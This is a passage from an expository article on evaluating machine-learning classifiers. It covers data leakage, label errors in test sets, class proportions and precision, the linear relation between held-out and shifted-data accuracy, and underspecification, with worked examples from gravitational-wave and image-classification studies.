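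Part of the failure comes from the catalogue. Its 21 equations of state have only 11 distinct combinations of the three constants, and holding out the highest or lowest incompressibility forces the model to extrapolate. The average error was about 121 MeV in those two cases, but it was still 47 MeV for equations of state inside the range whose constants no other entry shared. Earlier physics work also suggests that the first part of the signal depends mostly on rotation, so there may be little for a model to learn. The catalogue signals were also free of noise. When Mitra added realistic detector noise, even the random split gave an R² slightly below zero.

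In one of the same study's classification tasks, a model had to name the equation of state from the list of 21. Accuracy fell from 67% under a random split to 42% when Mitra held out whole patterns of rotation, though 42% is still far above the roughly 5% that guessing would give.

Holding out whole groups doesn't always lower a score. In a second catalogue, a classifier had to identify which of four masses the original star had. Its accuracy was 59% under a random split and 76% when whole rotation speeds were held out. Mitra's explanation, which was not tested separately, is that signals with the same rotation look alike even when the masses differ, so familiar rotation speeds in the training set misled the model. When the task was instead to estimate the mass as a number, holding out rotation speeds made little difference (R² fell from 0.72 to 0.70), but holding out a whole mass reduced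 R² to 0.15. The model's average estimate for the heaviest stars, of 40 solar masses, was 24. A model may therefore do well when one kind of group is held out and badly when another is, so the right group to hold out is whatever will be new in use.

### Testing on a later period

Examples can also resemble each other because they were recorded close together in time. Detector noise recorded an hour apart is more alike than noise recorded months apart, and a random split puts neighbouring hours in both the training and test sets. In use, a classifier trained on past data has to handle future data. A split by time imitates this by training on an earlier period and testing on a later one.

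How much a random split inflates the test score depends on how much the data drift over time. Across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth found that random splits raised the AUC by 0.023 on average compared with splits by time. Where the data had no real drift, the difference was near zero.

Tiki and Huerta (2025) split their data by time in *A Practical Study of Lightweight Neural Gravitational-Wave Detection in Real LIGO Noise*. They trained four copies of a small network, each with different random starting values, on simulated merger signals and 12.2 days of LIGO noise recorded between 1 December 2019 and 27 January 2020. They tested the copies on 22.7 days of data from 28 January to 29 February 2020, which contained 13 confirmed gravitational-wave events. One copy found eight of the events, and the other three found nine each. One copy raised one false alarm, and the others raised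 none.

Zero false alarms in 22.7 days is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If false alarms arrive at random with an expected number μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. Three false alarms in 22.7 days is about 48 a year, which Tiki and Huerta give as their upper limit at 95% confidence. The test also extends only a month ahead, within one observing run, so it can't show how the network would perform after a later detector upgrade.

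### Choosing models on the test set

Leakage can also occur after training, when developers use test results to decide which model to keep. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model on the same 1,000 examples, and each has a true accuracy of 98%, the standard error of each score is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1000), or 0.44 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the highest of the twenty scores would on average be almost 1.9 standard errors too high, at about 98.8%. Versions trained on the same data share many of their errors, so the actual excess is usually smaller.

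In Roth's comparison, leakage from using test results to make choices had some of the largest effects. Choosing between model configurations this way raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Each inflated the score in 92% of the datasets. Using the test set to decide when to stop training added 0.008. The gain from choosing seeds disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows or more, as would be expected if it came from chance. Some of the gain from choosing configurations remained even at 100,000 rows, because some configurations are better than others.

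A whole research community can reuse a test set in the same way. Roth blames years of reuse for the lower scores that models get on a reproduced ImageNet test, though slightly harder images would also lower every model's score.

The usual remedy is a final test set that developers use only once, after they have made all their choices. Tiki and Huerta compared twelve network designs and many settings on data from June to August 2019. They also used data from this period to set the detection threshold, choosing the lowest one they tried that gave no false alarms in a noise sample less than a day long. They kept that threshold for the 2020 data. In a simulated year of later noise, the median network raised 20.5 false alarms a year at that threshold. That is about one every 18 days, so they could hardly have measured the rate from less than a day of noise.

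For developers who need to consult a test set more than once, Roth points to the "reusable holdout" of Dwork and colleagues (2015), which controls access to the held-out data and limits how much developers can learn about it from each query.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A test score also depends on the test labels being right. Suppose that a fraction e of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong at random, and that a classifier has a true accuracy a. Its measured accuracy is then

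a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

because it gets credit either for being right where the label is right or for being wrong where the label is wrong. With 3% wrong labels, true accuracies of 98% and 96% appear as 95.1% and 93.2%. The scores are too low, but the ranking is correct. Systematic errors are more harmful. If a classifier has learned the labellers' habitual mistakes from the training set and repeats all of them, it scores 100%, while a perfect classifier scores 97%.

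Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, carried out an early large audit of test labels using a method called confident learning. The method uses a model's probabilities for examples it did not train on to estimate how often examples of each true class carry each label, which gives the likely number of errors. It then flags that number of examples, choosing those with the lowest values for the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged example, and the team counted the label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. Across ten well-known test sets, they estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average.

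For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 labels. The workers rejected 2,916 of those, or 5.8% of the 50,000. Experts then examined a sample of the photographs the method had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated share of problem labels in the whole set to nearly 20%. More than half of the problems in that sample were pictures with two valid labels.

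Later audits have relied more on people. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 photographs with the help of model suggestions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs showed objects from several classes. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, seven annotators took about two years to review the scanned documents. They found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels. The errors were frequent and consistent, and a model trained on such labels learns to predict them with high confidence.

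The corrected labels are uncertain too. Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) compared the new ImageNet labels with an earlier relabelling by Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020, *Are we done with ImageNet?*). The two relabellings disagreed about whether the original label was right for 14% of the photographs, a larger share than the newer one found to be mislabelled.

Correcting a test set's labels seldom changes the ranking of image classifiers much, but it can reorder models with similar accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues found the ranking of 34 ImageNet models essentially unchanged after removing the errors they had identified. Among the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, the top two kept their places, while the third, EffNetV2, fell to fifth. EffNetV2 was trained on ImageNet labels and gained 1.2 points from the correction. The two models that overtook it were trained on images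 paired with text and gained 2.3 and 2.6 points. Part of these gains came from the new scoring, which accepts any valid label for a photograph with several objects. But EffNetV2 also scored lower than both models on photographs with only one valid label.

Northcutt and colleagues saw a much larger reversal when they scored models only on mislabelled photographs with a clear correct answer. The best model by the original labels fell to 29th of 34, and the worst, a small network called ResNet-18, rose to first. They suggest that larger models learn systematic label errors more readily. However, they had used a closely related network, ResNet-50, to select these photographs and propose the new labels, which probably favoured models of the same family.

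On some benchmarks, correcting wrong labels changes the ranking of models considerably. After *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test of whether models can tell if an object appears in a picture, some of the top models fell to the bottom of the ranking. The original labels were wrong more often for one answer than for the other, so the errors penalised some models more than others. For systems that translate questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction.

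A developer who makes a test deliberately difficult by keeping only the examples that current models fail will collect many labelling mistakes. Guo ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet photographs and kept the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the annotators, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. Such examples are a good place to start checking labels by hand, but the check should also include a random sample, because models' predictions can match a wrong label.

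### The wrong proportion of signals

A test set with correct labels and no copies of training examples can still contain the wrong mix of cases. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. In signal searches, the most common difference is that the test set has a far higher proportion of signals than the data the classifier is used on.

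Let π be the share of candidates that are signals, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

With one signal per 1,000 candidates, the earlier classifier with 98% accuracy had a precision of under 5%. Halving its error rates, to give a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, raises accuracy to 99% for any proportion of signals, but precision is still only about 9%. With one signal per 100 candidates, precision would be 50%.

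Developers can correct for this without building a test set that has one signal per thousand examples. If each class looks the same in the test as in use, they can measure recall and the false-positive rate separately and put the expected share of signals into the formula. The formula also gives the false-positive rate required for a given precision. With the same recall, 90% precision at one signal per thousand requires a false-positive rate of about 0.011%, or one false alarm in 9,000 noise examples.

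Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier meets this target would take about 27,000 noise examples with no false alarms. The labels would also have to be almost perfect. If 0.3% of the examples labelled as noise were really signals, which is roughly the rate in the KMTNet images, a flawless classifier would appear to raise about 80 false alarms.

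## How closely does accuracy on new data follow held-out accuracy?

Even without leakage or wrong labels, a held-out test covers only the source its data came from. To learn how well its score predicts accuracy on other sources, researchers have compared the scores of many trained classifiers on two labelled test sets, one ID and one OOD. They first noticed a regular pattern when they tried to make the second test set as similar as possible to the first.

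### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). Developers had competed on both for almost ten years, so high scores might have reflected tuning to the particular test images. The team took new images from the original sources. For ImageNet, they used only Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals.

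The team also repeated the labelling. The original CIFAR-10 project had paid students to label images, so two of the team's graduate students labelled the new candidates. The final set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, crowd workers marked which photographs in grids of 48 showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. The team included original test photographs in the grids to measure their selection frequencies too, then picked ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes so that their frequencies matched those of the originals.

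Every model was less accurate on the new images. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place. The top ImageNet model dropped to third, but the model that replaced it had been only 0.4 points behind. For ImageNet, a straight line described the relation well (in percent):

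new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so each percentage point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.69 points on the new one.

This slope is evidence against Roth's explanation for the drop, that years of reusing the test images had inflated the scores. If developers had been tuning their models to the old images, the most recent models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Chance can't explain the drop either, because a test of 10,000 photographs measures accuracy to within about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably harder, although they could not rule out that tuning had contributed about the same amount to every model's drop.

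Two further versions of the ImageNet test showed how easily such a difference can arise. All three versions came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the team checked each by hand for wrong labels. On the main version, whose photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.73, accuracy averaged 11.8 points below the original test. It averaged 3.2 points below on a version with photographs that more workers had marked (0.85), and 2.1 points above on the version with those that the most workers had marked (0.93). The choice of photographs therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. On each version, the models again fell near a straight line.

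The new images do not seem to have been harder for people. On CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was not significantly affected even by the new images that the models classified least accurately.

### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data normally rises with held-out accuracy, a training method that raises both may have produced a better classifier in general, without making it especially good at handling new data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates these two effects. They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on held-out data to 75% on new data, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new data, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

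Let acc₁ and acc₂ be a model's accuracies on the old and new test sets, and let β(x) be the accuracy on the new set that ordinary models with accuracy x on the old one typically reach. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

According to the line Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet results, a model with 80% accuracy on the old test set should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 percentage points.

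Taori and colleagues scored 204 ImageNet models and fitted β to the 78 that had ordinary training. On four test sets collected differently from ImageNet, the fits had r² values of 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.83. Many of the other models used methods meant to increase robustness, usually to artificial changes such as blur or added noise. Most of these methods gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs from a new source. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which gained up to about two points, but another model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

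A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on the new data. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny changes chosen to fool it. On one test for mistakes among near-identical video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting this difference in accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

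On one test set, which contained only photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified, accuracy did not rise in a straight line with held-out accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on these photographs, and accuracy rose steeply among models that were more accurate than ResNet-50. A test set assembled from one model's failures can therefore exaggerate the differences between that model and its successors.

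### Three thousand models, two tests each

By 2020 most of the evidence came from ImageNet and from rebuilt test sets. In 2021 Miller and colleagues added results from more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to the large neural networks of the time. They trained many models on data from one source, measured each model's accuracy on a held-out test set and on a test set from another source, and plotted one accuracy against the other, with a point for each model.

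They plotted both axes on the probit scale, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.9% into about 3. On an ordinary percentage scale, a line with a slope above 1 must somewhere give accuracies above 100% or below 0%. The probit scale has no upper or lower limit, and the points fell much closer to a straight line on it. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the models' probit-scaled OOD accuracies that the line accounts for.

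| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | The same objects with other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
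| Camera-trap photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, networks trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training algorithm or regularization (a penalty that discourages overly complex solutions), or stopping its training early, moved it only along the line. Models trained on random samples of the CIFAR-10 training set, some as small as 1% of it, also stayed on the line that models trained on the full set followed, with an R² of 0.99. More data from the same source should therefore raise both accuracies without lifting a model above the line.

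In the camera-trap results, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the scratch-trained networks scattered widely around theirs. For tissue images from a hospital not represented in the training data, Miller and colleagues found no precise line.

### Why a line?

Recht and colleagues had already sketched one way for a line to arise. Suppose that each model j has a skill s_j, that each image has a difficulty τ, and that the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then averaging over the images gives

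Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

A second test set has its own μ and σ, but the model's skill, s_j, is the same. Both probit-scaled accuracies are then linear in s_j, so they are linear in each other. Harder images in the second set lower the line, and a wider range of difficulty makes it flatter. The team offered this as an illustration and warned against treating it as the true explanation.

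Miller and colleagues proved a result for data in which each input x is a list of d numbers and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs of each class scatter around a centre yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. In the new data, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ, where Δ is a random vector of length 1. Here α scales the separation between the classes, γ scales the noise, and β sets how far each centre moves along Δ.

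A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by a list of weights θ, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. For inputs labelled +1, this total has a normal distribution with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. The other class mirrors this one, so

Φ⁻¹(acc_D) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).

Putting in the new centre and the new noise gives

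Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/γσ) × θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The slope is therefore α/γ, the factor by which the signal-to-noise ratio has changed. If signals in a search arrive at 70% of their former strength and the noise stays the same, the slope is 0.7.

The last term is what scatters classifiers around the line. It contains the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction Δ. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. With thousands of dimensions, a random displacement is almost perpendicular to the weights and barely affects the classifier. The theorem makes this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the line is at most

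(β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.136 for 100 dimensions. If the line predicts 87.5% accuracy, a classifier could score from about 84.5% to 90%. For 100,000 dimensions the limit is 0.0043, which allows a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Miller and colleagues simulated this setting with a slope of 0.7. A held-out accuracy of 95% has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1.151, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87.5% on the new data.

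| Held-out accuracy | Accuracy on new data | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 87.5% | 2.5 times |
| 98% | 92.5% | 3.8 times |
| 99% | 94.8% | 5.2 times |

The best classifier loses the fewest points, but its number of errors grows by the largest factor.

The conversion also shows that a useless change can increase effective robustness. If the 95% classifier answers half of its inputs by tossing a coin, its accuracy becomes 72.5% on held-out data and 68.8% on new data. The line predicts only 66.2% on new data for a model with 72.5% held-out accuracy, so the coin adds about 2.6 points of effective robustness.

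The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that noise has the same shape before and after the shift. If the noise grows more in some directions than in others, classifiers that weight those directions differently lose different amounts of accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions, unlike the variation in real images, and 0.93 when it varied by direction in the same way as the images.

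Another assumption is that Δ does not depend on what the classifiers learned. It fails for Lee and colleagues' near-galaxy networks because these networks relied on galaxies that most of the asteroids in the test lacked.

### The same question for 172 pairs of datasets

Miller and colleagues asked which shifts produce a linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues tested many more shifts in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022). They took nine kinds of network already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on one of 36 image datasets, and tested them on held-out images and on other datasets with the same labels. This gave 172 pairs of datasets and more than 31,000 networks.

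Accuracy on the new data rose with held-out accuracy along a clear line for only some pairs of datasets, such as clip art for training and sketches for testing. For other pairs, nearly all networks had about the same held-out accuracy, often close to 100%, but very different accuracies on the new data. Sometimes every network failed on the new data, regardless of its held-out accuracy. For some pairs, such as photographs from two camera-trap locations, there was no visible relationship between the two accuracies.

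Held-out error predicted error on new data better than any other measure that Wenzel and colleagues could take from a single dataset, including calibration, error on artificially corrupted images and error under adversarial changes. After they predicted each network's accuracy on new data from its held-out accuracy, the other measures explained little of the remaining differences. Error on *other* new datasets, however, was a better predictor than held-out error. This suggests that a team choosing a classifier for a new survey should prefer the one that does best on several other surveys, if it has labelled data from them.

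Averaged over all the tasks, the nine kinds of network had held-out error rates between 10.1% and 14.5%. On new data their error rates roughly tripled, to between 36.4% and 44.3%, but their ranking stayed the same apart from ties.

Wenzel and colleagues never found that better held-out accuracy systematically went with worse accuracy on new data. Other papers have reported this pattern, including *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024). The latter produced it by adding enough wrong labels to the training data.

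### Tables, molecules and proteins

Later studies tested the relation on data other than photographs. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) used tabular data, such as loan or student records, and found a correlation of 0.81 between held-out and OOD accuracy across all models and tasks. This figure pools different tasks, so part of the correlation may come from some tasks being easy on both old and new data. The tasks furthest from the trend were those whose class proportions had changed most. Held-out accuracy and the change in class proportions together accounted for 99.6% of the variation in OOD accuracy. The change in class proportions should also matter in a search for signals, where the share of signals often differs greatly from their share in the training data.

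By 2025, some researchers were controlling for held-out accuracy before looking for other patterns in OOD performance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) subtracts what in-domain performance predicts, then tests whether a language model that does well on one OOD test also does well on others. *CNS-Bench* (2025) controls for held-out accuracy in image classifiers and finds that larger networks have better OOD accuracy because their held-out accuracy is better, not because of size itself.

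The evidence from chemistry and biology is more mixed. Most of it concerns regression, where models are judged by the size of their errors. *ChemTorch* compared four models of chemical reactions and found that their ranking stayed the same on several kinds of new reaction, including reactions with larger molecules than those in the training data.

In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 48 small networks and measured the correlation between the networks' ranking on validation data and their ranking on test data from the intended use. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 for properties of molecules, 0.19 for cells' responses to unfamiliar drugs, and close to zero for two protein tasks.

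The two protein tasks failed for different reasons. In one, the networks had to predict how well variants of a protein performed, and every variant in the new data outperformed every variant in the training data. The validation set therefore could not show which networks extrapolated well. The chosen network had a mean squared error of 22.92, although another of the 48 reached 20.58. In the other task, hardly any network did better than always predicting the training average, so the networks had little skill to compare.

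A ranking of models may hold on one kind of new data but not on another. In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 network designs that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The rankings from two tests, one holding out drugs by chemical framework and the other by overall chemical similarity, agreed on 59 of the 66 pairs of designs. When both the drug and the protein were new, 51 of the 66 pairs reversed relative to the chemical-framework test. One design came first in all three easier tests and last in this one. The team trained every design from scratch for each test, so the results bear on the choice of design and do not show one trained model's accuracy on two datasets. They do limit Wenzel and colleagues' advice to validate on other new data, since that data may differ from the training data in different ways from the data the model will meet in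 use.

Critics have also questioned how much the original lines prove. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) ask whether test sets that produce a line are suitable for studying shortcuts, since relying on shortcuts should lower a model's accuracy on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds subsets that depart from the overall pattern in a test set where held-out accuracy and accuracy on new data have a correlation of 0.89.

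### Choosing between close competitors

A high R² can give too much confidence in the ranking of similar models, because R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. Let u be the slope of the line, s the standard deviation of the models' held-out accuracies on the probit scale, and e the standard deviation of their scatter around the line. Then

R² = u²s² / (u²s² + e²).

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the scatter is 0.05, which is about one percentage point near 87.5%. If most of the models have held-out accuracies between 87% and 98% (s = 0.5), R² is 0.98. If most are between 94.5% and 95.5% (s = 0.05), R² is only 0.33, even though the models are just as close to the line.

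Miller and colleagues compared simple old methods with modern networks, but a team building a classifier usually chooses among a few good networks. If the scatter in this example follows a normal distribution, a classifier with a true held-out accuracy of 98% is almost certain to beat one with 95% on the new data, while a classifier with 95.5% would beat the 95% one only about 69% of the time. The team may not know which of those last two has the higher true held-out accuracy, because each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points when measured on 1,000 examples.

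*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar case from medicine, in which six networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans had held-out accuracies too close to tell them apart. On scans from an outside source, their accuracies were spread over 17 percentage points. The network with the best validation accuracy did worst on these scans, while another lost almost no accuracy. The narrow range of held-out accuracies explains why they failed to predict the networks' order on the outside scans, but not why the networks' accuracies there differed so much. Wenzel and colleagues also found pairs with similar held-out accuracies and very different results on new data.

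### Forecasting the level

Even when the relationship is a perfect line, predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data requires the line's slope and offset, and a held-out test measures neither. With a slope of 0.7 and no offset on the probit scale, 95% held-out accuracy corresponds to 87.5% on new data. If harder examples also lower the line by 0.5, accuracy on new data falls to about 74%. Recht and colleagues' three ImageNet tests show that the offset can change a lot even when the images come from the same source.

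Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that estimating the line requires labelled examples from the new source. About 1,050 of these are enough to measure any classifier's accuracy directly, with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence if the accuracy is near 87.5%. The line is then mainly useful for guessing how future models will do, or for deciding whether a better held-out score is worth pursuing. Miller and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a line on a new shift if similar shifts have produced one, but its slope would still be unknown.

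A modest loss of accuracy can greatly reduce the precision of a signal search. On the line with slope 0.7, a classifier with 98% held-out accuracy gets 92.5% on new data. If it makes errors at the same rate on signals and on noise, and one candidate in a thousand is a signal, its precision falls from just under 5% to about 1.2%. Astronomers would have to check about 80 candidates for each real signal, instead of the 20 or so they would expect from the held-out accuracy.

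## Why can classifiers with the same held-out accuracy behave differently on new inputs?

Networks with nearly the same held-out accuracy, like the six that classify brain tumours, can behave differently on new data, partly because they may rely on different features of the input. Some of these features may be shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but predict it differently, or not at all, in new data. A problem is underspecified when models perform equally well on the training and held-out data but behave differently on new data.

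### Two features, one score

Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, both are normally distributed with mean y and variance 1, and they are independent given the label. In the new data, x₁ has the same distribution as before, but x₂ has mean −y. For example, in a telescope search that separates real objects from artefacts, x₁ might measure the shape of a source and x₂ the light of a nearby galaxy. The mean of x₂ would change sign if galaxies appeared near the real objects in the training images but near the artefacts in the new ones.

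For a linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂), the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has mean w₁ + w₂ and standard deviation √(w₁² + w₂²) on training inputs labelled +1. As in the calculation by Miller and colleagues, dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the accuracy on the probit scale, so

held-out accuracy = Φ((w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)).

In the new data the standard deviation is the same, but the mean for inputs labelled +1 is w₁ − w₂, which gives

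new accuracy = Φ((w₁ − w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)).

| Weights | Held-out accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | Φ(1.2 / 1.020) = Φ(1.177) = 88.0% | Φ(0.8 / 1.020) = Φ(0.784) = 78.4% |
| (0.2, 1) | Φ(1.2 / 1.020) = Φ(1.177) = 88.0% | Φ(−0.8 / 1.020) = Φ(−0.784) = 21.6% |
| (1, 1) | Φ(2 / 1.414) = Φ(1.414) = 92.1% | Φ(0 / 1.414) = Φ(0) = 50% |
| (1, 0) | Φ(1 / 1) = 84.1% | Φ(1 / 1) = 84.1% |

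Swapping the two weights doesn't change the formula for held-out accuracy. The classifiers with weights (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) would therefore score the same even on an unlimited held-out set, although their accuracies on new data differ by almost 57 points.

Equal weights give the highest held-out accuracy any classifier can reach on these data. A developer who chose by that score would pick (1, 1) over (1, 0), gaining eight points on the held-out set but doing no better than chance on new data. Researchers have found similar reversals in subsets of real datasets. The theorem of Miller and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the shift points in a random direction among many dimensions. This example has only two dimensions, and the shift lies exactly along a feature that most of the classifiers use.

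### Models that differ only by chance

The classifier with weights (1, 1) fails because the shortcut improves held-out accuracy, so any procedure that maximises that accuracy will use it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They argue that many other failures occur because a training procedure can often return many models with nearly the same held-out accuracy, only some of which work in the new setting. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which model the developer gets. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting parameters.

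One of their simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that rate but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 per day both for β = 1.2 with D = 1 and for β = 0.25 with D = 20. Yet the model predicts that about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second.

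D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in practical systems. They trained each system many times with small changes, usually only to the random seed, and confirmed that the versions had similar held-out scores. They then gave the versions stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe one kind of behaviour.

| Task | Versions compared | Held-out result | Stress test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
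| Naming objects in photographs | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.11 points | Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Naming objects in photographs | The same 50 networks | As above | ObjectNet, photographs of objects in varied settings and positions | 25.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.2 points |
| Finding eye disease in retinal images | 10 networks | Similar AUCs | Images from a type of camera not used in training | AUCs more widely spread (p = 0.007) |
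| Classifying skin conditions | 10 networks | Similar accuracies | Separate scores for each skin type | Wider spread for one skin type (p = 0.03) |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 versions of the language model BERT | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation of the model's gender associations with the share of women in each job | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Predicting kidney injury from hospital records | 15 networks of three designs | 34.6 to 36.6 on a precision-recall score | Records with shifted times and fewer laboratory tests | Lower scores, more widely spread |
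| Predicting eye pressure from genes | 1,000 linear models using different near-duplicate genetic variants | Similar errors | People from outside the mostly British training population | Errors much more widely spread |

The effect of the random seed depends on the new inputs. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was more than twenty times its held-out value on pixelated photographs, but only about twice that value on ObjectNet. Every ResNet-50 network did badly on ObjectNet, and changing the seed shifted accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point. Underspecification explains why networks with the same held-out accuracy diverge, but it doesn't explain the accuracy they all lose on ObjectNet.

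The medical imaging results are weaker. Each compares only ten networks, and the test with the new camera used 287 images. D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types for unusual variation. Even if no skin type had unusual variation, four independent tests would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower.

Held-out accuracy also poorly predicted which version would do best on the stress tests. Among the ResNet-50 networks, it had no reliable correlation with accuracy on the corrupted photographs. This doesn't contradict the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found, because these networks' held-out accuracies cover such a narrow range.

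In the pronoun task, a model can use the grammar and meaning of a sentence, or it can guess that "she" is the nurse and "he" the mechanic. Versions with stronger gender associations were hardly more accurate on the held-out set (the rank correlation was 0.08), so high accuracy did not depend on this shortcut. The kidney networks relied on when hospital staff ordered laboratory tests. When the researchers altered those patterns, two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients and times. Yet in a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time stamps had the same held-out performance. When a problem is underspecified in this way, developers may be able to remove a shortcut without losing held-out accuracy.

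D'Amour and colleagues consider their results an underestimate because changing the seed produces only a small part of the range of models that a training procedure could return.

### Pneumonia or hospital?

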